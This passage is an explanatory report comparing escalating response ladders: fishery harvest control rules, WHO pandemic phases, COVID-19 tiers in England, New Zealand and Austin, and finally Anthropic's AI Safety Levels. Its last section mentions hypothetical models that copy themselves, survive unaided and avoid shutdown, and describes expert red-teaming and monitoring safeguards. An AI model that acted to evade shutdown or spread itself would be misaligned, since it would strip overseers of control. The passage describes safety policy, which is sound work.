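| 80,000 | 0.24 | 17,100 | 0.30 | 20,700 |
| 50,000 | 0.15 | 7,000 | 0.30 | 13,000 |
| 41,000 | 0.12 | 4,700 | 0.30 | 10,600 |
| 39,000 | 0.12 | 4,300 | 0 | 0 |

For most of the decline, the ramp cuts catches more than the closure rule does. Below the trigger, boats take a smaller share of a smaller stock, so when the stock halves from 100,000 to 50,000 tonnes, the catch falls by 73%, compared with 50% under the closure rule. But the ramp still allows fishing at 39,000 tonnes, when the closure rule would have stopped it.

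On the US Pacific coast, managers use the "40–10" rule, which compares the stock with its estimated size before anybody fished it. *An Evaluation of Rebuilding Policies for U.S. Fisheries* describes a version in which boats fish at FMSY when the stock is above 40% of that unfished size and not at all when it is below 10%. In between, F rises from zero to the target. If it rises in a straight line, the formula is:

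F = FMSY × (biomass ÷ unfished biomass − 0.10) ÷ 0.30

The rule for groundfish off Alaska, such as pollock and cod, also slopes down to a cutoff, but a much lower one. For the best-studied stocks, North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *BSAI Groundfish Fisheries* gives this formula below BMSY, the biomass that supports the maximum sustainable yield:

F = FMSY × (biomass ÷ BMSY − 0.05) ÷ 0.95

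The fishing mortality rate (F) reaches zero when the stock is at 5% of BMSY, the biomass that produces the maximum sustainable yield. This rule sets the overfishing limit, and managers set actual quotas below it.

If the unfished stock in the example was 250,000 tonnes and BMSY is 100,000, all three rules start cutting F at the same stock size. At 50,000 tonnes, F is 0.15 under the ICES formula, 0.14 under the Alaskan one and only 0.10 under 40–10, because 40–10 reduces F to zero at a much higher stock size.

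### Ramps and closures over several years

A closure rule can also make a fishery open and close repeatedly. Suppose the example stock has fallen to 50,000 tonnes and is breeding badly, so that the fish left after each year's catch grow in total weight by only 15% a year. Under the closure rule, boats catch about 13,000 tonnes in the first year and 11,000 in the second. The stock is then below 40,000 tonnes, so the fishery closes for the third year. It reopens in the fourth, closes in the fifth and reopens in the sixth. Under the ICES formula, boats catch between 6,500 and 7,000 tonnes every year. Their total catch over six years is about 12% lower (40,100 tonnes against 45,400), but 47,900 tonnes of spawning fish remain instead of 34,800.

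A crew with a loan to repay would probably prefer the ramp, while someone who cared only about tonnes landed by year six would prefer the closure rule. Such preferences also matter in more serious models. *Harvest strategies for climate-resilient fisheries* (2021) compared policies for simulated stocks in a changing climate and found that the best decisions differed greatly depending on whether the model treated people as averse to risk. It also found that rules linked to biomass partly made up for changes in a stock's growth rate, even when nobody updated them.

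*Robust fisheries management strategies under deep uncertainty* uses simulations of North Sea cod to compare catching a fixed tonnage each year with catching a fixed share of the stock. The fixed tonnage kept catches stable but could cause overfishing when the stock was small. The fixed share responded better to changes in stock size and had a clearer range of safe settings, but neither policy met the sustainability targets over the whole period. These results favour adjusting catches to stock size, but they don't directly compare a ramp, which also reduces the share as the stock shrinks, with a closure line.

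No simple formula is optimal in every model. *Direct and ancillary benefits of ecosystem‐based fisheries management in forage fish fisheries* calculated the optimal fishing rates for Pacific sardines over time and found that they differed considerably from those under two ready-made rules. But managers can apply a simple rule without knowing which model of the sea is correct, and fishers can check the calculation.

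### Where the ramp ends

ICES's rule can also cut the advised catch abruptly. Below a second level, which ICES calls the limit, there is a high risk that the stock will produce too few young fish. If the proportional formula would not bring a stock back above the limit in the short term, ICES advises whatever smaller catch would. If even a complete halt to fishing would not be enough, or the forecast depends too heavily on assumptions, ICES advises zero catch.

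Northeast Atlantic mackerel was below its limit in 2025. ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025) put the spawning stock at 2.74 million tonnes, compared with a limit of 3.07 million and a trigger of 4.12 million. With a target fishing mortality of 0.191, the formula gives 0.191 × 2.74 ÷ 4.12, or 0.127. That meant a 2026 catch of 299,010 tonnes, 48% below the previous year's advice, and a 57% chance that the stock would still be under the limit in 2027. ICES instead advised 174,357 tonnes, a 70% reduction, to lower that chance to 50%. Even with no fishing, the chance would have been 39%.

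The mackerel limit is 74% of the trigger, so the proportional formula alone covers only about the first quarter of a decline below the trigger. Below the limit, the stricter test applies, and it depends on a forecast. The Pelagic Advisory Council (PelAC), which advises EU authorities on fish such as mackerel and herring, questioned the forecast ICES used. According to PelAC (2026), an ICES working group had based its forecast on the average number of young fish since 2014, but the group that drafted the advice asked for the average since 2017 instead. That change lowered the recommended catch by 42%, from 299,010 tonnes to 174,357. Under the original, more optimistic forecast, the proportional cut was presumably enough to get the stock over the limit.

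A depleted stock can also lead to the closure of fisheries for healthier stocks nearby. Three groups of cod mix in and around the North Sea for part of the year, and the southern group is in the worst state. WeAreAquaculture's *ICES advises zero catch for North Sea cod in 2026* describes an alternative that ICES calculated but did not recommend, which would have allowed a catch of 12,280 tonnes from the other two groups. Under that option, the southern group would have had a 67% chance of falling below its limit. A complete closure would still have left a 44% chance, so the other fleets would have given up their whole catch to reduce the risk by 23 percentage points.

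The Pacific sardine rule looks like a cliff and is smoother than it looks. Managers subtract a cutoff of 150,000 tonnes from the biomass and allow boats a fraction of what remains:

Catch = 0.87 × (biomass − 150,000) × fraction, up to 200,000 tonnes

US managers set the catch limit for Pacific sardines by subtracting a cutoff of 150,000 tonnes from the estimated stock, then multiplying the remainder by a harvest fraction and by 0.87, which allows for sardines in Mexican and Canadian waters. In an average breeding year the fraction is about 0.11, so a stock of 400,000 tonnes allows a catch of roughly 23,700 tonnes and a stock of 200,000 allows 4,700. The limit falls gradually to zero as the stock nears the cutoff. But a cannery needs a minimum supply of fish to cover its rent and wages, so it may close well before the limit reaches zero. Managers closed the main sardine fishery in 2015, when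 their estimate of the stock fell below the cutoff.

A stock can collapse too quickly for a rule that lowers catches gradually to soften the loss for crews. Alaska cut its catch limit for Bering Sea snow crab from 45 million pounds to 5.6 million in 2021, then cancelled the season for the first time in October 2022. Surveys suggested that around ten billion crabs had disappeared since 2018, following a marine heatwave. The fishery reopened in 2024 with a small quota.

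### Limits on yearly change

Advised catches can also fall sharply when a stock is healthy. Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *Blue whiting Micromesistius poutassou* (2025) summarises the long-term strategy agreed by the governments whose fleets fish blue whiting. The stock is well above its trigger, but when ICES applied the strategy for 2026, the advised catch fell by 41%. Crews and processors have to plan around such large changes, so some rules also limit how much a quota can rise or fall in a year.

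The mackerel advice shows how a 20% cap on annual cuts would affect a depleted stock. ICES calculated the effect of reducing the 2025 catch of about 755,000 tonnes by 20%, to 604,000. The stock would have had a 73% chance of being below its limit in 2027, compared with 79% with no reduction and 50% with the catch that ICES advised. If managers kept cutting by 20% a year, the catch would first fall below 299,010 tonnes in the fifth year and below 174,357 in the seventh. Each cut would be bearable, but boats would for several years take far more from the depleted stock than the formula allows.

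Limiting increases in catch is safer because managers have less to reverse if an apparent improvement in the stock turns out to be a measurement error. In its June 2026 advice on blue ling off the Faroe Islands, ICES (2026) capped its recommended catch at 20% above the recent average. A US rule for recreational fishing (Federal Register, 2023) lets managers loosen restrictions by 10% when a stock is below its target size and by up to 20% when it is somewhat above it.

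Managers can also cushion a decline by limiting catches in good years. In the Bering Sea, the total quota for all groundfish cannot exceed two million tonnes, however many fish there are. This keeps the pollock quota well below what the stock alone would justify. When pollock biomass dropped by 30%, managers left the 2026 quota almost unchanged. The council's director understood that its scientists saw no need for a further buffer because one already existed, according to National Fisherman's *NMFMC sets 2026-27 groundfish TACs for Alaska waters*. The tradeoff is that the fleet catches less when pollock are plentiful.

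Without that kind of cushion, a small cut may only postpone a large one. EU ministers cut the eastern Baltic cod quota by just 16% for 2019, despite strongly negative scientific findings. The fishery closed in the second half of that year, according to *Decline and diversity in Swedish seas*.

### How often managers follow the rule

Ramps are far from universal. A team led by Chris Free at the University of California, Santa Barbara collected the rules for all 507 federally managed US stocks and groups of stocks and sorted them into seven types, which *Harvest control rules used in US federal fisheries management* (Smith, 2022) sets out. Some rules set a fixed tonnage, some set a fixed share of the stock, and some lower the share as the stock shrinks, in steps, along a ramp or with a mixture of both. In a press release, UC Santa Barbara (2022) said that managers too often allow the same percentage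 to be caught whatever the stock size, and recommended ramps.

Part of the reason is that a ramp requires a biomass estimate, and some stocks have no reliable one. For the least-studied Alaskan groundfish, the overfishing limit is normally the average catch from 1978 to 1995, which stays the same whether the stock is growing or collapsing.

Even where scientists have a good formula, ICES can only advise ministers, who then negotiate the catch limits. Gilmour and Bell (2026), in *Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK*, checked 79 limits for 2026 against ICES advice. Of these, 31 (39%) passed, 46 failed and two could not be scored. The number of passes rose from 27 in 2020 to 36 in 2024 and 2025, then fell in 2026. The test is strict, and a limit that matches the advice still fails if countries have habitually overfished the stock. One quota for sole failed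 because a clause let boats catch about 36 tonnes of it in a neighbouring area. The results show that the advice often fails to control the total, although ministers did not necessarily ignore the scientists in every case that didn't pass.

Some of the departures were deliberate. The government told the UK Parliament that it had set quotas above ICES's headline advice for 18 stocks, including some quotas that cover only accidental catches of severely depleted fish. A trawler fishing for haddock will also catch some cod, and a cod quota of zero could keep it in port. The EU and UK have agreed to look beyond the advice for single stocks and consider social and economic effects, according to the Scottish Government's *Mixed fisheries and depleted stocks*. This is forbearance, but it is easier to justify than most, because the full cut would fall on boats that are fishing for other species.

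Catches can far exceed the advice when nobody has authority over the whole fleet, as has happened with mackerel. The countries that fish it have long failed to agree on shares, so each has declared its own quota, and since 2010 their combined catch has exceeded the advice by 39% on average. In December 2025 the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands set a total for 2026 of 299,010 tonnes, the figure the proportional formula gives without the step for stocks below the limit. The Faroese government presented this as following ICES's principle for long-term fishing. WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction* called the statement "striking", given how much lower ICES's recommendation was. The four also agreed percentage shares, listed in the UK government's *Agreed record of fisheries consultations*, which add up to 79.45%. Their boats could therefore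 catch about 237,600 tonnes, over a third more than ICES had advised for all countries combined.

*North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) reported that in September 2026 ICES more than doubled its advice, to 352,938 tonnes for 2027, because the stock was back above the limit. In *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026), the chair of a Scottish industry group said the improvement vindicated the 2026 decision. That is hard to accept, because ICES now puts the stock at 3.2 million tonnes, whereas a year earlier it had forecast about 2.78 million for 2026 even with no fishing. The milder cut cannot have produced the difference, so either the stock did better than expected or the earlier estimate was too low. The industry may have been right that the 70% cut was excessive, but it could not have known that in December.

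Atlantic bluefin tuna had a similar history, but regulators eventually cut its quota more sharply. In the years before 2007, the commission that manages it routinely set quotas above the scientific advice and barely enforced them. *Trade-Based Estimation of Bluefin Tuna Catches in the Eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean* reports that the quota fell from 36,000 tonnes in 2006 to less than 13,000 in 2011.

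In the US, scientific advice has more force. Off Alaska, for example, managers must set each quota at or below the acceptable catch for that species, as *Ecosystem-based fisheries management forestalls climate-driven collapse* explains. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2023*, 21 stocks were subject to overfishing at the end of that year, 343 were not, and the status of another 142 was unknown. The comparison with Europe isn't quite fair, since many US stocks, unlike mackerel, stay within one country's waters.

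### Who bears the cut

Regulators usually divide a fishing quota among fleets by percentage. In the Bering Sea, after deductions for community programmes and accidental catches, boats that deliver to shore plants get 50% of the pollock, factory trawlers 40% and boats that deliver to processing ships 10%, according to PolicyRisk's *New Catch Limits Set for Alaska's Bering Sea Groundfish*. If the amount to be shared falls by a tenth, each group loses a tenth of its quota, so nobody has to decide whose boats will stop and no group gains by arguing that another should be cut first. The EU also divides its quotas among member states by fixed shares, though these shares have long been disputed, according to *Media's role in agenda-setting*.

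The same percentage cut hurts some boats more than others. According to the UK government's *Economic outcomes of annual negotiations for UK fishing opportunities in 2026*, the UK's quotas from its main international negotiations fell by 18% in weight for 2026 but only 12% in value. A boat that depends on mackerel has a much worse year than those averages suggest. WeAreAquaculture's *European fisheries ministers strike deal on 2026 catch limits* reports that EU ministers cut their mackerel limits by 70% for the first half of 2026, and that Ireland, which has the largest share of the EU's western quota, would be affected most.

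Fishers tend to benefit later if the stock recovers. *US fishing policy is boosting fish populations, not constraining most fisheries* (2023) summarises research finding that, under legally required rebuilding plans, catches and revenue fell in the first years but returned to their earlier level or higher within a decade. Ten to 15 years after rebuilding began, catches from fully recovered stocks were 51.9% higher than from comparable EU stocks, although this figure leaves out the stocks that never recovered, which makes the result look better.

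Whether a crew gets that reward depends on what the other boats do. A mackerel that an Irish boat leaves in the water can swim into Norwegian waters, where somebody else may catch it the same season. The EU applied the 70% cut, while the other four countries' total fell by only 48%. In *Four-party mackerel agreement sidelines EU, rewards overfishing and creates unlevel playing field*, Europêche, the EU industry's lobby group, asked Brussels to act against the overfishing and broker a deal covering every coastal state, but did not ask for the EU's own limit to be raised to match.

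## What happened when pandemic alert levels were tied to action?

Pandemic alert levels can be much vaguer than a fishing rule, which sets a catch limit in tonnes. Some levels only describe how far a disease has spread, while others require action, such as closing a town's pubs. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has no power to close anything, so its levels are mostly descriptive. But a government can write a WHO level into its emergency plan, and a vaccine maker can write one into a contract, so that reaching the level triggers decisions that WHO doesn't make.

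### Six phases and a mild pandemic

WHO began dividing the approach of a flu pandemic into phases in 1999. A plan that preceded the one in force in 2009 recommended national actions for each phase, to make countries' responses more predictable. The 2009 version had six phases. Phases 1 to 3 covered viruses that mostly infected animals and rarely passed between people. Phase 4 meant sustained outbreaks in one country, phase 5 meant outbreaks in two countries in the same WHO region, and phase 6 meant that the virus had also taken hold in a second region. The definition of phase 6 did not depend on how ill people became.

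WHO posted this version on 25 April 2009, when a new H1N1 virus, soon known as swine flu, was already spreading in Mexico and the United States. An outside review committee's report, published in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), gives the fullest account of the next few months. WHO stayed at phase 3 on 25 April, moved to phase 4 on 27 April and reached phase 5 on 29 April. It had planned for rapid containment, using quarantine and antiviral drugs to stamp out the first outbreak. By the time it declared phase 4, the virus had reached Canada, Spain and the UK, and WHO's advisers agreed that containment was impossible.

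WHO had three million courses of the drugs in storage for a containment operation, and Roche, the manufacturer, then agreed to let it send them to Mexico and 71 poorer countries instead. The first shipments arrived on 7 May and the last on 25 May. This worked because WHO already had the drugs and had rehearsed shipping them.

On 11 June WHO declared phase 6, the top of its six-level scale, but called the pandemic moderate and said that most patients recovered without treatment. Keiji Fukuda, a senior WHO official, had warned reporters that a higher phase would mean wider spread rather than sicker patients. That was hard to convey about the highest level on the scale. WHO made it harder by associating pandemics with "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" on its website until 4 May, then removing the phrase without saying so.

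Many governments had based their plans on these phases. WHO staff examined 119 national plans and found that 68% followed the phases in the previous edition, while only about half of countries had set their own triggers. Some countries began their planned measures before they had any cases, while for countries hit early, the global declarations came too late. The UK had expected to convene its crisis committee at phase 4. According to the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the government's emergency planning office, officials met a day before WHO declared that phase because of worrying news from Mexico.

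### The vaccine contracts

Phase 6 had its largest financial consequences in vaccine contracts. Factories need months to make a flu vaccine and can't supply everyone at once, so some governments had signed advance purchase agreements to reserve doses before a vaccine existed. Some of these agreements took effect when WHO declared phase 6. Because phase 6 was defined by geographic spread, the declaration could trigger this spending even if the disease was too mild to justify it.

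According to Hine's independent review for UK ministers, *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (2010), the UK's plans allowed for up to 132 million vaccine doses, or about two per person. The virus turned out to be milder than the bird flu planners had expected, and one dose was usually enough. Williams reported in *Public Finance* that the government used a break clause to reduce its order from Baxter but had no such clause with GlaxoSmithKline, so it had to buy more than it needed. However, *The Independent*'s *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* quotes Hine's team as finding that neither advance agreement contained a break clause, so the one for Baxter may have come from a later contract. The health department still held just over 20 million doses, due to expire by October 2011, after health staff in England had given about 4.88 million to priority groups.

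The decision to order vaccine looks better given what governments knew at the time. Of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals that spring, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those 58 died. In August 2009, US presidential advisers described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, a range whose midpoint was about five times the later estimate. Governments had to order while the severity was still unclear, and Hine thought the UK's preparations were good value given how cheap vaccination is compared with the lives it can save. The contracts' weakness was that they made it hard to buy less once the news improved. The UK's Health Protection Agency acknowledged that nobody had developed triggers for stopping actions. Hine recommended that officials consider more flexible triggers than the WHO and UK alert levels, according to CIDRAP's *UK pandemic review cites lessons learned for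 future planning*.

Critics accused WHO of rushing to phase 6 to enrich vaccine makers. The review committee found no evidence of commercial influence and concluded that WHO had waited until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. It criticized the phases themselves as needlessly complex, with "more stages than differentiated responses". It thought they were more useful for planning than for managing a pandemic, and it wanted a simpler structure that kept national operations separate from the global description.

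WHO issued new interim guidance, *Pandemic Influenza Risk Management*, in May 2013. The later edition, *Pandemic Influenza Risk Management Guidance* (2017), has four phases: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. The phases describe the global situation, and each country is supposed to choose its measures based on its own risk assessment. A country without cases no longer has to explain why it hasn't acted at phase 5, but outsiders can't use the phase to check whether a government has done what it should. The old trigger partly remains, because WHO's Director-General can still declare a pandemic separately from the phases, and the guidance accepts that a contract may depend on that declaration.

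### One legal emergency level, then two

WHO's main legal alert is separate from the flu phases. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty binding on 196 countries, the Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The term means an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the international spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. Until 2025 the regulations had only this one alert level.

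The Director-General must consult a committee of experts before deciding whether to declare an emergency. A declaration leads to temporary recommendations, which can cover surveillance, travel or the treatment of patients but do not bind governments. The Regulations require a country to notify WHO and give its reasons if its health measures delay travellers or goods for more than 24 hours. WHO can ask the country to reconsider but cannot penalise it for refusing.

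In 2009 WHO recommended keeping borders open. Some countries cancelled flights to Mexico anyway, and several banned pork from North America even though pork did not spread the virus. WHO declared the same kind of emergency for COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, and the UK's mandatory lockdown began 53 days later. The declaration did not require a lockdown or any other particular restriction by any date, so the gap does not show that anyone broke a rule.

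The amended Regulations, in force in most WHO member states since 19 September 2025, add a "pandemic emergency", which MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) describes as the new highest alert level. It applies to an international emergency caused by an infectious disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also threaten to overwhelm health systems and cause serious social or economic disruption, and it must require faster and closer international action. These conditions correct the main fault of phase 6, which did not depend on how much harm the virus was doing.

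South Centre (2025) notes that the amendments give WHO no new powers but aim to help countries cooperate on fair access to vaccines, treatments and tests. After the higher declaration, each government still decides whether to close schools. Burci (2026), in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*, traces the amendments to an initiative by the United States, which nevertheless rejected them in July 2025.

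### England's three tiers

National and local governments can attach restrictions to an alert level. On 14 October 2020, England placed each area in one of three tiers, called medium, high and very high. The previous lockdown had been extremely costly, and infection rates varied widely by region. By late October, about one person in 45 had the virus in the north-west and one in 200 in the south-east, according to *Association of tiered restrictions and a second lockdown with COVID-19 deaths*.

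In tier 1, people could meet in groups of up to six, pubs and restaurants closed at 10 pm, and the government encouraged working from home. Tier 2 also banned households from mixing indoors. Tier 3 extended the ban to many outdoor places, closed many pubs and limited travel out of the area. Shops stayed open in all three tiers, according to *The Effect of COVID-19 Restrictions on Routine Activities and Online Crime*.

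Ministers considered infection rates, how fast they were growing, the ages of those infected and hospital capacity, but no published number automatically moved an area up a tier. In Greater Manchester, ministers argued for days with local leaders about money for businesses that tier 3 would close. Talks broke down when ministers were offering £60 million and local leaders would accept no less than £65 million. On 5 November, 22 days after the tiers began, a national lockdown replaced them.

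In *Modelling the impact of the tier system on SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, Laydon, Mishra and colleagues (2021) estimated how the tiers affected R in 310 local authorities. R is the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect, so an outbreak grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below. They estimated R for each area and week from cases, deaths and antibody surveys, then fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of the tiers from the trend that all areas shared. Because three weeks of data would have been too little, they worked out which tier each area's restrictions would have matched since 1 July.

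Tier 1 had no detectable effect beyond the national trend, tier 2 reduced R by 6%, and tier 3 reduced it by 23%. Suppose that R would be 1.3 in an area without a tier:

| Tier | Calculation | R | New infections from every 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 × 1.00 | 1.30 | 130 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 0.94 | 1.22 | 122 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 0.77 | 1.00 | 100 |

In this example, tier 2 slows the outbreak a little and tier 3 only just stops it growing. Laydon and colleagues estimated that 288 of the 310 areas would have had an R below 1 if all of them had been in tier 3 when the second lockdown began, compared with the 90 that actually did.

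The tier 1 result is weak evidence that its restrictions were ineffective. Gatherings had been limited to six people nationally since 14 September, so the effect of that limit was already part of the trend, and moving into tier 1 changed little. Transmission had also started to fall in late September, before the tiers existed. The study shows associations, not proven causes, and its model assumed that no tier could raise R. It also treated the first-stage estimates of R as exact, so the quoted range of 5% to 7% for tier 2 is probably too narrow. Still, the gap between tiers 2 and 3 is large enough to suggest that most of the benefit came from tier 3.

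After the second lockdown, England returned to slightly modified tiers and later added a fourth. A third national lockdown replaced those in January 2021.

### New Zealand's four levels

New Zealand announced a four-level alert system on 21 March 2020. At level 1, life was close to normal inside a closed border. Level 2 limited gatherings and required distancing. Level 3 kept most people at home but let some businesses trade without customer contact, and level 4 closed everything except essential services. The country entered level 4 on 25 March and moved down through levels 3 and 2 to reach level 1 by 8 June. The government subsidised wages at firms that lost income, which helped employers survive the upper levels.

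Each level described both the spread of the disease and the restrictions, but ministers decided when to change levels and sometimes acted before the spread matched the description. The government's chart reserved level 4 for sustained and intensive transmission with widespread outbreaks. In August 2021 the whole country went into level 4 after a single community case, because ministers feared the more infectious Delta variant. Acting this early was the opposite of forbearance, and it suited a policy of eliminating the virus, since tracers can follow a handful of cases but not thousands. Because people already knew the rules for each level, the government could change levels within hours.

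It is hard to tell how much the alert levels contributed to New Zealand's low death toll in the first two years of the pandemic, because the country is a group of remote islands and had closed its border. A two-level system with the same border closure and early lockdown might have done about as well. The government replaced the levels with a "traffic light" system in December 2021, once most adults had been vaccinated.

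### Austin's triggers

Austin, Texas, introduced staged COVID-19 alerts in May 2020. Researchers and city officials calculated the thresholds, whereas most alert systems relied on expert opinion to set theirs. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) explains how the method works.

The researchers started with a limit of 331 intensive care beds, the number local hospitals could give to COVID-19 patients. They simulated the epidemic for a year from October 2020 and searched for triggers that gave at least a 95% chance of staying within that limit at the lowest total social and economic cost. Each day in blue, the mildest stage, counted as one unit of cost, a day in yellow as 10, in orange as 100 and in red as 1,000. Orange banned indoor dining and larger gatherings, and red represented a stay-at-home order.

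The city moves up a stage when the seven-day average of new COVID-19 hospital admissions passes a threshold, and moves back down when the average falls below that threshold. It must stay in each stage for at least two weeks. The calculated thresholds were 10 admissions a day for yellow, 20 for orange and 120 for red. Yang and colleagues chose admissions because case counts depend on how many people get tested, and deaths come weeks after infection.

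They tested these triggers against four alternatives in 300 fresh simulations each.

| Rule | Trigger for the red stage | Median days in red | Chance of running out of intensive care beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages, protecting intensive care | 120 admissions a day | 14 | 2.7% |
| Two stages, yellow and red | 90 admissions a day | 65 | 1.7% |
| Four stages, protecting hospital beds in general | 200 admissions a day | 0 | 20% |
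| Based on France's thresholds | COVID-19 patients in 60% of intensive care beds | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard Global Health Institute thresholds | 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% |

With only yellow and red stages, the city has no moderate way to slow a rising outbreak, so it needs the red stage for much longer. The French-style trigger leads to more closure and more risk than the first rule. Intensive care occupancy is a late trigger, like bank capital, because patients reach intensive care some time after infection. By the time 60% of beds are full, many of the people who will need the remaining beds have already caught the virus.

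The 14 days in red depend partly on the model's weights, which count one red day as equal to ten orange days and so favor long periods in orange over short ones in red. A restaurant owner who can't open the dining room in either stage might choose different weights. The model also assumes that people will keep complying. *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, an earlier study of a two-stage version, found that the triggers were fairly robust to changes in general transmission but not to weaker protection of vulnerable people.

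Austin spent longer in red than the simulations had suggested. In October 2020 hospitals cut their estimate of available intensive care beds from 331 to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. Researchers recalculated the triggers and the city lowered them, but the city waited until admissions were rising to tell the public. Austin stayed in red for 48 days, from 23 December to 9 February. The number of patients in intensive care peaked just below 200 on 12 January.

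By late March 2021, Travis County, which includes Austin, had reported 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 residents, compared with 161 for Texas as a whole and 120 in Houston's county. The Austin area also spent fewer days than any other hospital region in Texas under the state's winter restrictions on surgery and businesses. These figures are encouraging, but places differ in age, wealth and caution, and some of the study's researchers worked for the city. The near miss in January is better evidence that the trigger was set at roughly the right level, though the outcome could easily have been different.

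### The five tests

| Ladder | Specified response? | Affordable? | Largest jump | Automatic? | Way down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO's six phases | Only broadly, though some contracts were exact | Preparation was; large vaccine orders were expensive | Phase 6, when contracts took effect | Criteria for spread, but WHO decided | Unclear; WHO declared the pandemic over in August 2010 |
| International Health Regulations | No; WHO writes recommendations for each event | Depends on what governments choose to do | Small in law | No | Yes, after expert advice |
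| England's tiers | Mostly, with local differences | Tiers 1 and 2 for most firms; tier 3 needed aid | From the tiers to national lockdown | No | In principle, but lockdown came first |
| New Zealand's levels | Yes | Level 4 only briefly and with subsidies | Into level 4 | No | Yes, and the country used it repeatedly |
| Austin's stages | Partly; measures could change | Red was very costly | From orange to red | Largely, though officials could revise the numbers | Yes, after two weeks |

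Affordability differs here from the upper bank zones because a pub in tier 3 had often lost its main activity altogether. Whether a pub could bear the step depended on whether someone else paid, so the argument over Manchester's £5 million was about the ladder itself. Austin's rule is the closest of the five to an automatic one, but the city could set its own thresholds and had to work within state law, so a red stage did not always bring the model's stay-at-home order.

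### Did the mild steps delay a strong one?

England's experience supports a serious objection to graduated responses. In September 2020 ministers chose weaker measures over a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to interrupt the growth in cases. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, a circuit breaker in late September or early October could have made the November lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, judged the six-person limit on gatherings and the tier system "unlikely to be effective" in its *Module 2 Report*. Wales had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four UK nations between August and December, and Hallett thought failed local restrictions were probably part of the reason, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*.

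In an epidemic, a step too weak to bring R below 1 lets infections keep growing, which leaves more for the next step to deal with. A government that has just announced a new tier may also want to give it time to work, which would lengthen the delay. Small steps can avert too little in any field, but the harm done while finding that out rises quickly when the problem is multiplying.

The strongest evidence for graduated restrictions comes from Scotland, which also used local measures that autumn. The Inquiry found that Scotland introduced stringent measures quickly, its cases grew more gradually, and it avoided a nationwide lockdown. Italy's regional tiers also did better than England's. Research cited in *Is a tiered restrictions system an effective intervention for COVID-19 control?* found that R fell below 1 in every Italian tier, and more sharply in the stricter ones. Neither comparison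 is an experiment, but both suggest that graduated restrictions can work if even the lower levels are strict enough.

Governments can also act too late when there are no middle steps. The UK had no tiers in March 2020 and locked down too late. The Inquiry cites modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July. It also found that if the milder restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

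Tier 3 of England's system might have been strong enough, but ministers put too few areas in it. Laydon and colleagues estimated that it would have stopped growth in most places. Even with more areas in tier 3, an R just below 1 would have brought infections down slowly, and hospitals were already filling, so a lockdown might still have been necessary by November. The case for acting earlier is stronger than the case for having only one big step.

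Austin's simulations support having the middle steps, but they assume that the city moves to red as soon as admissions require it. The Welsh Government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, and began a two-week "firebreak" 18 days later, on 23 October. If R is 1.22, as in the tier 2 example, and each round of infection takes about five days, new infections double in roughly 17 days, slightly less than that delay.

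## What did Anthropic's AI Safety Levels require, and why were the higher ones dropped?

In September 2023, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) modelled loosely on US biosafety levels (Anthropic, 2023). Biology laboratories take more precautions at each biosafety level, from BSL-1, for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, to BSL-4, for viruses such as Ebola. Under the RSP, the more dangerous a model's abilities, the stricter the safeguards Anthropic would need before it could keep training the model or release it.

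The comparison fails in two ways. The viruses that need BSL-4 already exist, whereas the higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had built, and Anthropic admitted that writing rules for them was like building an aeroplane while flying it. The consequences of falling short also differ. A laboratory with no BSL-4 suite can study something other than Ebola, but an AI company's main activity is building the next model, so a rule that stops it from doing so is much harder to bear.

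### The first ladder

The policy covered catastrophes, meaning roughly thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that would not have happened without the model. Anthropic had to have one set of measures in place before it trained or stored a model, mostly to prevent theft of its weights, and another before anyone used the model, including its own staff.

| Level | Trigger | Before training or storing the model | Before anyone uses it |
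|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic thieves; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, misuse detection |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive unaided | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to beat and states can beat only at significant expense | Intensive attacks by experts that fail to get dangerous help; automatic detection; controls on internal use |
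| ASL-4 | Anthropic would define it before training an ASL-3 model | Undefined | Undefined |
| ASL-5 and above | An ellipsis | | |

Anthropic described ASL-3 in detail. It could release a model only if world-class experts spent at least many dozens of hours on each dangerous topic and failed to get seriously useful help from the model. It would also keep records of users' requests and the model's answers for at least 30 days. Anthropic only guessed at what would trigger ASL-4. A model might qualify if AI had become the main source of national security risk in an area such as cyberattacks, or if the model could spread in the real world and avoid shutdown indefinitely. Anthropic warned that its ideas about the higher levels were so speculative that the final version would probably look quite different.

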